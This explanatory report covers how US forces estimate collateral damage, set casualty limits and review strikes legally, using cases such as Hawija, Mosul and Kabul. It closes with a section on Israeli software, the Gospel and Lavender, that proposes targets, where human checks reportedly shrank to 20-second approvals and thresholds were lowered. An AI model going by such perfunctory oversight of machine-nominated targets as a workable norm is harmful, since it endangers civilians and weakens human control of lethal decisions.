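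Suppose the clinic near the depot has two floors of 3,000 square feet each, and half of it lies in the outer part of the radius. The affected area is then 3,000 square feet. If the command's table assumes 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day and two by night, the daytime estimate is 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5 and the night estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to eight and two.

Staff may replace the table's assumed numbers with observations of who comes and goes, known as pattern-of-life data. The refined estimate is valid only while those observations continue. Without them, the estimate depends on how well the table fits the place. Marc Garlasco, a military adviser to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, told Defense Daily in 2021 that when he worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, planners used old census figures, which biased their models. He had since been working with a US university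 on better sources, such as grouped mobile phone data that show when people are in an area.

The count also depends on how analysts classify people. Under American doctrine, civilians who choose to shield a target are taking part in hostilities, so analysts leave them out of the count. They include civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into shielding it, and those whose reasons for being there are unknown. At a dual-use site, they count everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless they have more specific intelligence.

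The estimate is probably too high for many of the buildings on the worksheet, because the table uses maximum numbers and the radii are rounded up. For a building left off the worksheet, the estimate is zero, however many people are inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff never to present the total as a precise casualty count.

### The casualty limit

Until 2018, staff compared the total with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The Secretary of Defense or the President set it for each operation, and a regional commander could set it if they had not. Under the 2015 edition, an estimate at or below the limit counted as low, even if it was well above zero. If only the daytime estimate exceeded the limit, staff added "Night attack only". If the estimates for every period exceeded it, the final result was high, an outcome possible only at level 5. The decision then went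 to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it.

The number of expected civilian casualties that triggered high-level approval varied a good deal between wars. Gregory McNeal's *Guest Post*, a 2011 article for the legal website Lawfare, reports that in Iraq in about 2005, the Secretary of Defense or a higher authority had to approve any pre-planned strike expected to cause 30 or more. In Afghanistan in about 2010, they had to approve any pre-planned strike expected to cause even one, although some reports suggested that Central Command's commander had since received that authority.

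Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traces the idea of a fixed limit to a dispute on October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. At the time, he ran the cell that operated the Predator drones. Defense Daily reported that an armed Predator had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, and that the American air commander wanted to fire. A lawyer at Central Command objected that nobody knew who the four people around Omar were. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but Omar drove away and the Americans lost him.

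Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. Gersten says the purpose was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the lawyer would have to stand down and the commander could decide. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that the limits, which look like a restriction on commanders, were also meant to protect them from objections.

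The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. Later it depended on the target. Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules became looser at the end of 2016. Officers could ask for a higher limit. As a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten would telephone General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15 for a particular strike. He says Austin agreed every time. If that was typical, the limit made officers seek approval but rarely prevented an attack.

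The Pentagon stopped using the limits in 2018 and removed them from the next edition of the instruction. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found them "to be either effective or useful". But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a limit forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a conflict, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm, though he gave no figures. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought that a limit of zero had backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

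Holewinski cares about the discussion that a number forces, while Deptula objects to one particular number. Garlasco raised a more basic problem, that a limit has little value if nobody can trust the estimate staff compare with it. Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza, where software proposed many of the targets, also describe casualty limits set in advance.

### The estimate and the legal judgment

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and CDE estimates only the harm. An attack under the casualty limit might therefore still be disproportionate, for example if four casualties are expected and the target is one parked truck. An attack with forty expected casualties might exceed the limit but be lawful if it would stop a missile launch against a city.

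The fifth question covers both the legal judgment and the level of approval, but when the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the casualty analysis, they repeat only the part about whether to refer the decision upward. They treat the estimate as one consideration among many, alongside the commander's objectives, the law, the risk to friendly forces and the wider political risk, any of which may outweigh it. They add that the method neither limits nor increases a commander's legal obligations. A commander can have a complete and accurate estimate and still have the whole proportionality judgment to make.

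### When the analyst starts to recommend

The CDE analyst starts as a critic, reporting that a clinic lies in the hazard area or that eight casualties are likely. With the third question, the analyst also becomes a recommender, suggesting changes that would reduce the harm, such as attacking at another hour, approaching from another direction or aiming at another part of the target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that these changes restrict the attack more at each level and can increase the danger to friendly forces and the chance that the attack will fail. The analyst therefore has to work with the planners who match weapons to targets, who act as critics of the analyst's advice, to ensure that a change does not defeat the purpose of the strike.

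Some of the advice is binding. "Night attack only", for example, is a condition of the low estimate, so a crew that attacks by day is outside the approved plan. Advice about the direction of attack is usually optional for guided weapons. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reclassified it as a recommendation unless the weapons planning itself requires it. They recognise that air defences may make the recommended approach impractical.

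Collateral damage estimation has less authority than a no-strike list. A high estimate sends the decision to a more senior person but does not forbid the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that the method should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. Pilots and ground controllers make rough estimates in a hurry, often just by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" with more risk, and normally do not allow these estimates to include level 4 analysis.

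The two roles are in some tension, because an analyst who has found a way to lower the estimate has contributed to the plan and may be less inclined to question it. The stopping rule makes this worse by ending the search as soon as the analyst finds an acceptable version of the attack.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list what the method does not cover. The most important exclusions for civilians near a target are:

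- weapons that malfunction, unknown errors in delivery and changes that the crew makes to its tactics
- civilians who happen to be passing, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless staff can predict their presence with reasonable certainty
- secondary explosions, in which the attack sets off explosives or fuel at the target.

The method also does not apply to nuclear weapons or cyber operations. It does not cover cluster munitions or certain long-range unguided shells beyond level 3, or the extra rounds that artillery crews fire to correct their aim. Staff do not have to use it for direct-fire guns of up to 105 mm, including those on the AC-130, the type of aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital. The figures assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the hazard can extend much further on flat, open ground. The method is unsuitable for training exercises, because planners accept more risk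 in war.

Most of these gaps are reasonable, since no table can predict a faulty guidance system or a passing car. But the excluded risks still exist, so a commander who sees an estimate of zero has to remember that it holds only under the method's assumptions.

### Hawija, 2015

On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition against Islamic State attacked a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the group made car bombs. Explosives at the factory blew up and destroyed many other buildings. The Dutch defence minister told parliament in 2019 that about 70 people had died, including an unknown number of fighters, according to TRT World's *Minister confirms Dutch air strikes killed about 70 civilians in Iraq*. Later official assessments put civilian deaths alone at about 70. In a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member gave a figure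 of 85.

The ministry had expected no civilian deaths. It explained that the factory was on an industrial site and that, according to its intelligence, no civilians lived near the target. It also said that earlier strikes on similar targets had given no reason to expect such large secondary explosions.

The hazard area in a CDE depends on the attacker's weapon, but much of the destruction at Hawija came from explosives already in the building. In the 2015 edition of their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude such secondary explosions from the estimate and give a weapons cache as an example. They ask commanders to "remain cognizant" of the added risk but provide no way to estimate it. This edition appeared six months after the attack, but its summary of the main changes does not mention the exclusion, so the previous edition probably had the same gap.

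This left the Dutch to rely on experience, which was a poor guide because the factory held far more explosives than the stores the coalition had already attacked. The attackers knew that the building contained explosives, which were both the reason for the strike and the main danger to people nearby.

Parliament called for an independent inquiry, and the government appointed a commission chaired by Sorgdrager. The commission had to establish how civilians had come to be killed and what lessons to draw, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025). It reported on January 27, 2025. PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* describes the commission as highly critical of Dutch decisions before, during and after the attack. In the Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram*, a member of parliament said, paraphrasing the commission's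 judgment, that the Netherlands had bombed Hawija almost blindfolded. His paraphrase matches the government's later explanation. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Kirkuk for an error he attributed to inaccurate intelligence, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*.

If the ministry's account is correct, a perfect count of the people close to the factory would still have produced an estimate of zero, because the victims lived further away. The planners needed to know how much explosive was in the building and to draw a larger hazard area based on that amount. The standard method did not require them to enlarge the area.

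The results were also slow to reach the people who could have learned from them. The pilots saw the secondary explosion at once and reported suspected collateral damage, according to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija*. A Dutch F-16 filmed the damage the next morning, but the ministry did not trace the video until 2025, after the commission had published its report. The commission then reopened its inquiry and wrote an addendum. According to the Dutch government's summary, *Uitkomsten bekend naar extra onderzoeken Nederlandse wapeninzet Hawija in 2015* (2026), a second commission blamed the delay on misunderstandings, changes of staff, confusion over terms and the passage of time. A separate inquiry found that the detachment commander had written his report on the attack carefully and truthfully.

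On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reported in January 2021 that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and that earlier observation had suggested the building probably held few civilians. Staff did not make even an informal estimate of collateral damage just before the strike, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building.

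The officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the American investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known. John Emery, who has written about algorithms and due care in war, called the strike negligent and disproportionate, arguing that heavy civilian casualties were foreseeable in such dense urban fighting, whatever the observers had seen. A population table might not have helped much, because such tables are based on ordinary habits, and more than 100 people had gathered in one building during a battle.

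### How often strikes go wrong

McNeal's 2011 article reports that civilians were killed or injured in fewer than 1% of pre-planned strikes under Central Command that followed the process. McNeal attributed 70% of these cases to failed identification of the target, 22% to weapon malfunctions, and only 8% to a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm.

In 10,000 such strikes, fewer than 100 would cause casualties. About 70 of those would involve a misidentified target, 22 a faulty weapon and eight a deliberate choice. The CDE analyst assumes that the target has been identified correctly, and the method excludes malfunctions, so on these figures the calculation does not address the causes of 92% of the harmful strikes. It appears to work well for what it covers, but making it more exact would prevent little of the harm.

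McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, drew on interviews, court documents, training materials, official guidance, press reports and leaked documents, but his article did not link the percentages to any one of these. He called the paper a draft, invited corrections and said his conclusion depended on the accuracy of his statistics. He also argued that critics of targeted killing had overlooked the care that the military takes. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, his summary of the research, gave the same percentages for "collateral damage", a broader term that can include damaged buildings. He acknowledged there that forces cannot always follow the process in combat.

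McNeal's figures agree with the Joint Chiefs of Staff footnote that attributes most incidents to misidentified targets, but the two may not be independent because McNeal relied partly on official material. Hawija also does not clearly fit any of his three causes, because the target really was a bomb factory, the explosives inside did much of the damage, and nobody had knowingly accepted civilian deaths.

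A rate per strike also does not show how many people die when a strike goes wrong. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Defense Department accepted in a report that American forces had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Two strikes would barely change a percentage calculated over thousands of strikes.

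Any such rate also depends on someone discovering the casualties. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the military never compared expected deaths with actual deaths because it no longer investigated on the ground. He said the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had carried out ground investigations until 2015. Undercounting may therefore have been less serious when McNeal wrote than it was later.

Calls to test the method against real results go back at least to 2010, when a study for the Joint Staff recommended it. A follow-up study in 2018 found that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process with real-world data. Larry Lewis of CNA, a non-profit research group, worked on both. According to the 2018 study, as quoted by Defense Daily, commanders are refusing attacks or using less force without good reason if the estimates are too high, and strikes are killing civilians whom nobody expected to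 harm if they are too low. Lewis saw a systematic problem with strikes on buildings, which caused civilian casualties that the approval process had not anticipated.

The Pentagon replied that it regularly updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Its spokesman said that too many factors affect civilian casualties to isolate the effect of one software tool, such as those used to calculate hazard areas. Lewis strongly disagreed and called such statistics practical and necessary. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. It may well be hard to show how many lives a program has saved. It is simpler to compare the casualties predicted for each strike with the number found later, though this requires investigators to go and count.

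That comparison would show whether, for example, the assumed number of people in an apartment block is realistic. It would be less useful for rare events like Hawija, and it would not help with misidentified targets unless someone also recorded why each estimate was wrong.

### The depot

In the vehicle depot example, the method works much as intended. The analyst finds the clinic in the hazard area, estimates eight casualties by day and two by night, and looks for ways to reduce them. Under the old rules, a limit of 10 would have allowed an attack at any time, while a limit of five would have led to a night attack.

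The analyst mistakes the vocational college for part of the target, so the worksheet omits it and counts no civilians there. Suppose the college has 12,000 square feet of floor space, holds 15 people per 1,000 square feet by day, and stands in the inner half of the radius. If the analyst identified it correctly, the estimate would include another 180 expected casualties, raising the daytime total from eight to 188.

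As it is, the students' safety depends on the clinic. With a limit of five, staff would have restricted the attack to protect the patients, so the students would be at home when the bombs fell. With a limit of 10, the attack could take place in the middle of a lesson.

Two steps at level 1 give the analyst some chance of finding the college. The analyst has to work out the function of each part of the site and ask whether the depot serves civilians or has civilian staff. If the army employed civilian mechanics there, analysts would have to treat the depot as dual-use and count the people in it, but they would probably use the figure for a repair garage. The rule on images would at least give the analyst a recent satellite image, which might show students in the yard. That would not help an analyst who looked only at the land outside the fence.

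The depot may also have fuel tanks, and the estimate for the clinic leaves out what would happen if they exploded.

In September 2015, Dutch forces made a mistake like the one at the college when they bombed a suspected Islamic State headquarters in Mosul. TRT World reported that the building was a family home and that four civilians are believed to have died. More exact figures for the neighbouring houses would not have saved the family, because they were inside the target. *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), a Dutch inquiry report, recommends that planners consider how much time has passed between the last intelligence update and the attack. For the depot, that would be eight years, which an analyst could point out without knowing anything about the college.

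## Legal review and civilian-harm advisers

A military lawyer could also notice that the depot's record is eight years old. The lawyer sees the file before the commander decides, and the law requires planners to verify a target, so asking how old the evidence is falls well within the job. After 2022 the Pentagon gave the same task to newly appointed civilian-harm advisers and to red teams it trained, which are staff assigned to argue against a prevailing assessment. Since early 2025 it has cut most of these posts.

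### What the lawyer asks

The commander's lawyer applies the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality to whatever the staff have put in the target package. Because legal review has no fixed place in the American cycle, a lawyer may see the same target several times. For the depot, the questions and the answers in the file would look roughly like this:

| What the lawyer asks | When it usually comes up | What the depot's file shows |
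|---|---|---|
| Does the site contribute to military action, and would destroying it bring a definite advantage now? | Validation, and again before the attack | Yes, the army repairs trucks there |
| Does any part of it have special protection? | Search of the no-strike list | No match inside the fence |
| Have planners done everything feasible to verify the target? | From target development until the attack | An official record covers every building |
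| Could another weapon, hour or aim point reduce the harm? | Capabilities analysis | Yes, eight expected casualties by day and two by night |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | The commander's decision | Probably not, at either hour |
| Do the rules of engagement permit the attack, and who must approve it? | Validation and the commander's decision | Yes, and the commander may approve it |

A lawyer who approves a daytime attack based on this file has made no obvious legal mistake. The answers don't mention the vocational college because it isn't in the file. Only the third row leaves much room for argument, because the record is eight years old.

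Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, sets out what a decision-maker should learn from intelligence before an attack. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) Voss, an Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, includes some of the questions in the table and adds others about the evidence, such as when anyone last located the target, how certain the analyst is, and why. If the answers are not in the file, Voss thinks decision-makers must press for them before deciding.

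### Advice without a veto

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level", in peacetime as well as in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as customary law in every kind of armed conflict, according to its *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*.

The treaty lets states decide which headquarters get a lawyer. Armies used to assign lawyers to divisions or larger units, but they increasingly assign them to brigades as well, Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021). For air campaigns, the lawyers usually work at the central command.

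The United States objects to many parts of the protocol but accepts Article 82. The ICRC's *Availability of Legal Advisers* traces the role of lawyers in American operations to a law of war programme that the Defense Department launched in 1974, before the treaty was adopted. The current policy is DoD Directive 2311.01, issued in 2020. In a report on its Red Cross pledges, the U.S. government (2024) said the directive provides for lawyers to advise commanders and other decision-makers, and for procedures to ensure that forces comply with the law.

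Lawyers advise on an attack, but the commander decides whether to carry it out. Dinstein names one exception, Israel, where lawyers can in practice veto an attack. Elsewhere a commander may reject the advice, but at some personal risk. Dinstein expects a court to treat the refusal as an aggravating circumstance if the attack turns out to be a war crime. He also argues that a commander who relied in good faith on a lawyer's approval should not be convicted, provided the advice was not manifestly wrong. The lawyer might then face charges as an accomplice for wrongly dismissing doubts about the target.

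These rules give commanders a good reason to ask for advice, and Dinstein reports that they often ask for it themselves. The rules may also make a commander less willing to reopen the facts once a lawyer has approved the strike.

An Israeli commission that examined the 2006 war with Hezbollah thought that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time with lawyers. Dinstein replies that the lawyers work at large headquarters, where staff hold discussions anyway, and that it makes no sense to exclude only the legal discussions. The commission's worry about time hardly applies to targets identified long in advance, such as a depot that planners have had on file for eight years.

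### How a wrong fact gets past the lawyer

A legal opinion applies a rule to a set of facts. In the depot's case, the rule is that forces may attack military repair sites, and the assumed fact is that every building inside the fence is part of one. If one building is a college, the opinion is wrong even though the lawyer understood the law.

Lawyers can seldom check the facts about a target for themselves. Voss notes that they and commanders rely heavily on intelligence assessments, and quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which accepts that people who plan attacks cannot be expected to know the target personally. A reasonable decision based on mistaken intelligence can therefore still destroy a school.

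Proportionality review is most useful when planners know whom they would harm. If McNeal's figures are roughly right, most pre-planned strikes that harm civilians begin with a misidentified target, so a lawyer who never questions the evidence will miss the error behind most of them.

Lawyers do not have to accept the file as it stands, though. The same commentary says that even slight doubt obliges planners to call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. It also asks for a serious check of the accuracy of the information they receive. Voss suggests asking what is generally weak about that type of intelligence, how accurate this item is, what else could explain it, and what other evidence could support or disprove the conclusion.

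The limits of intelligence depend on its source. A photograph records one moment and cannot show the inside of a building, and if the image is poor, an analyst may be unable to tell a missile support vehicle from a large civilian van. An intercepted call shows at best what the speaker believes. A lawyer who knows these limits can ask for a second kind of evidence.

Some lawyers do question the facts. In 2001, a Central Command lawyer objected to the strike on Mullah Omar because nobody knew who the four people with him were. Everyone in the room could see that gap in the evidence. The depot's file has no such gap, since it gives a military function for each building. To find the error, the lawyer would have to distrust a record that looks complete, or routinely ask the date of every record.

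### How much doubt the law allows

The protocol's presumption of civilian status covers people as well as objects. Read literally, it rules out an attack whenever there is any doubt. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, argue that states have never fought by so strict a rule. They accept that enough uncertainty makes an attack unlawful, but hold that forces may sometimes attack despite some doubt. Neither the protocol nor the ICRC's commentary specifies how much doubt is allowed.

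Schmitt and Schauss also reject a single threshold, such as "more likely than not". They prefer to assess the whole situation, in which several factors depend on one another. They express these relationships as formulae but warn readers not to use them to calculate an answer, and they call their thoughts somewhat tentative.

Experts whom Voss cites similarly say that, in practice, decision-makers weigh the available intelligence against the urgency of the situation and the harm an error could cause. A commander whose troops are under fire from the depot's workshops might reasonably rely on an old plan of the site. A commander with a week to spare should want more intelligence, because getting one new image takes little effort and a mistake could add 180 casualties to the estimate.

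The military advantage of a strike can also be in doubt, and Schmitt and Schauss think people often neglect this doubt. If the enemy army had moved most of its truck repairs to another town, the old workshops would still look like workshops in a photograph, and a few mechanics might still work there, but destroying the workshops would gain much less than someone reading the file would expect.

This flexible standard probably describes real decisions better than a fixed number would, but it is hard for a lawyer to enforce because there is no agreed level of certainty that a file must reach. The lawyer depends on analysts to state their doubts clearly, and analysts may not have any doubts to report.

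### Kabul, 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. The Americans believed the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. He was an aid worker, and ProPublica reports that the strike killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported on the strike in November 2021. He found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

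The depot's problem is an old record, but in Kabul the drone was watching the car that same day, so asking when anyone had last looked would have reassured the staff. They needed someone to keep asking what else the driver might be doing as each new observation seemed to confirm the first suspicion. Said's legal finding also helps to explain why the Pentagon needed a remedy beyond legal review, since under the American good-faith rule a strike that kills the wrong people can pass a legal test both before and after it happens.

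The strike and a New York Times series on civilian deaths in American airstrikes led Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin to order a plan in January 2022 for reducing civilian harm. He released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. It drew on nine earlier studies, including work by the Air Force's inspector general, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

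### Advisers and red teams

The plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions for the department to finish by the end of September 2025. The fourth objective was to give targeting staff better knowledge of the civilians around a target. The fifth was to reduce misidentification and the biases that lead to it, partly through red teams.

American doctrine describes a red team as an independent group that explores alternatives in plans and operations, including from the adversary's point of view. Under the plan, red teams were to help prevent mistaken identification, sometimes at a set step in the targeting cycle but also throughout it. The Army reopened its red team school and held a six-week course in autumn 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most sensitive raids and strikes, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it compulsory before deployment.

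The lawyer asks whether the evidence is good enough to support an attack on the depot. A red team would instead assume, for the sake of argument, that the nomination is wrong and ask what would show it. The team would ask when anyone last looked at each building, and what would be visible from above if one of them were not a workshop. If it were a school, for example, students would arrive in the morning and few trucks would stop at its door. The team might not need a new photograph, because the collateral damage analyst's recent image should also show the buildings inside the fence.

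A red team that reads the same database record as the analyst will probably reach the same conclusion, and no team can examine everything. Suppose a command has 400 nominations, eight of which include a school or clinic missing from the records, and its red team has time to examine 40. A random 40 would include, on average, fewer than one of the eight. If the team instead picks the 40 oldest records, and half the errors are among them, it has a chance to catch four. A commander who refers only targets that seem doubtful would leave out the depot, as would happen with optional vetting.

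The Department of Defense then turned the plan into standing rules with *DoDI 3000.17*, an instruction issued in December 2023. It covers operations in which the use of force could harm civilians, with exceptions such as detention. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* calls it the first formal department-wide approach to the subject. The Joint Staff added its own instruction in July 2024 and revised the targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60*, that September. Congress had already written part of this into law. The defence act for 2019 required a policy on civilian casualties, and the act for 2023 required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central office to train and support the commands.

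By October 2024 the commands and offices involved had filled nearly all of the 166 planned posts, according to CIVIC (2024), an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war. But fourteen parts of the department told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they had trouble hiring and training qualified staff.

Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The duty to verify targets is indeed much older than the plan, but it falls mainly on the people who prepare and approve a strike, and in the Kabul strike those people had convinced themselves of a wrong conclusion.

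The new reviewers' effect is harder to judge. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the department set goals and measure the plan's effect, but the department refused. The available evidence is therefore mostly testimony. According to ProPublica, General Dan Caine told the Senate in writing, before it confirmed him as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that commanders saw benefits from the programme. In notes seen by ProPublica, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre, describes a special operations commander who ordered reviews of past errant strikes and changed procedures as a result. ProPublica also quotes officials who believe the policies would almost certainly have reduced deaths over the past year, though nobody collected the figures that could confirm this.

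### The cuts since 2025

In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became Secretary of Defense, the department's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each sent him proposals to close or shrink the centre. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The steering committee that ran it held its last recorded meeting in December 2024. The Army ended funding for red team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. The database was meant to help the centre with three of the nine purposes the law sets for it, but its loss is a little harder to judge because user tests had found it unusable at that stage.

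The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command cut its team from ten to one. ProPublica reported that Central Command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran, and former staff estimated that about 90% of the whole mission had gone. Hegseth dismissed the most senior military lawyers in February 2025 and has called such lawyers "roadblocks". The dismissals did not change the duty to provide legal advice, but they may have made junior lawyers more cautious about objecting.

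The centre had meanwhile begun developing an AI assistant to help staff analyse data on civilians near an operation. The Intercept reports that it cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97% in one Army exercise. The article gives no figure for accuracy, which matters more than speed for a site like the depot.

The DoD Office of Inspector General published its evaluation of the plan in May 2026. It found that the department had mostly or partly completed every objective by February 2025, but had fully met none of them by the end of September. The work on bias and misidentification was never more than partly complete.

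One unfinished part of the plan affects legal review. The plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff put standard terms into doctrine but did not define how confident an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. The inspectors thought this fell short of what the plan intended, but the Joint Staff replied that the plan had never asked for such a definition. A lawyer who reads "likely" in a file therefore still has no common standard to test it against.

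The inspectors also found evidence from only three of ten commands that their operational or contingency plans even partly covered the civilian environment. A depot that a command has kept on file for years could be in one of these plans.

The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires. Joint Staff and command officials had warned them that the cuts would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. Elbridge Colby, the head of policy, replied that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspectors answered that the law also gives the official and the centre specific tasks, and they listed their recommendations as unresolved.

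Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, went further, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times (2026). Just Security also argues that the findings prove a violation, but notes doubts about the office's independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). Officials would not let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. Most of the inspectors' evidence predates the war with Iran, so the report shows more about what the department dismantled than about how it chose targets in 2026.

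The depot's file would still go to a lawyer today, but the date of the record might go unquestioned unless that lawyer habitually checks dates or a civilian-harm adviser has time to read the file. Many commands have only one such adviser left.

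## When software proposes the target and people check it

In the depot example so far, an analyst chose the site and built the file, and other people looked for faults in it. Some armed forces now use software to propose targets. The proposals often come with coordinates and images, and an analyst decides whether they are right.

When software proposes targets, the analyst who used to build the case for a target instead receives a case from the software and has to look for errors in it. The organisation chart might not change, since the same analyst would work for the same commander. The no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate and the legal review would also remain.

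### The analyst becomes the critic

Suppose a program compares the target database with last week's satellite images and places the depot 212th on a list of 900 candidates. The entry gives the coordinates, the military code from the database and three pictures of army trucks at the gate. All of this is accurate. The four questions that separate a critic from a recommender now have different answers:

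| Question | When an analyst proposes the depot | When a program proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the target? | The analyst, after building the folder | The program, which also selects the supporting evidence |
| What does the checker know that the proposer did not? | Whatever the intelligence agencies hold, if someone asks them to vet the target | Perhaps nothing, unless the analyst looks outside the entry |
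| What may the checker do? | Warn the commander, set a condition or keep the depot off the target list | Accept the entry, reject it or ask for more evidence |
| Who must answer an objection? | The analyst, who can explain the choice or withdraw it | Nobody in particular |

Assembling a target folder also serves as a check. An analyst who takes the depot through all three stages of development has to write down what each building is for, and may notice that trucks never stop at one of them. If the analyst instead receives a finished entry showing trucks at a gate, there is no particular reason to look at the other buildings. The college can then be missed even though the program hides nothing, because nobody does the work that might have revealed it.

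Formally, the analyst has more power than the agencies that vet targets, because an analyst can reject the entry outright. But the analyst probably has to give a reason for rejecting an entry and not for accepting one. The analyst may also be unable to find out why the software ranked the depot 212th, since machine-learning systems generally do not show how they reach a result (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A colleague who had nominated the depot could explain the choice.

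### The Gospel and Lavender

Much of the public evidence about targets nominated by software comes from Israel's war in Gaza, and many of the witnesses spoke anonymously. The reporting centres on the Gospel, a tool that nominates buildings, and Lavender, which nominates people.

The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) confirms that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) exists and that it first used the tool in an operation in 2021. The army says the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says the tool's lists include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian buildings that, according to current and former intelligence analysts, the army attacks to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

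*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, drew on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely the person is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Human Rights Watch reconstructed the probable method from a book and a presentation by two officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The technique, positive unlabelled learning, starts with data on people the army already suspects. The program finds features these people share, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, then searches for the same features in everyone else. Nobody has confirmed which of the other people are civilians, so the program has no reliable examples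 of, for instance, innocent people who change phones often. Officers choose the rating above which a person can become a target.

The officers told +972 Magazine that before the war the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Approving a target meant cross-checking the evidence of the man's role, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. After the October 7, 2023 attack, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. Four of the officers said that Lavender at one stage marked about 37,000 people.

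About two weeks into the war, by the same account, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt the results without examining the evidence behind them. To confirm the identity of supposed junior militants, officers only had to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One senior officer said this check took him about 20 seconds per target and he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

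If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people, and checking their sex would clear only the women. The officers mentioned relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and men using a phone that a militant had given away.

The 90% figure is also less reassuring than it seems. The check on the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The senior officer said that on days with too few targets, staff lowered the required rating, and the program then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate in a sample drawn at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one.

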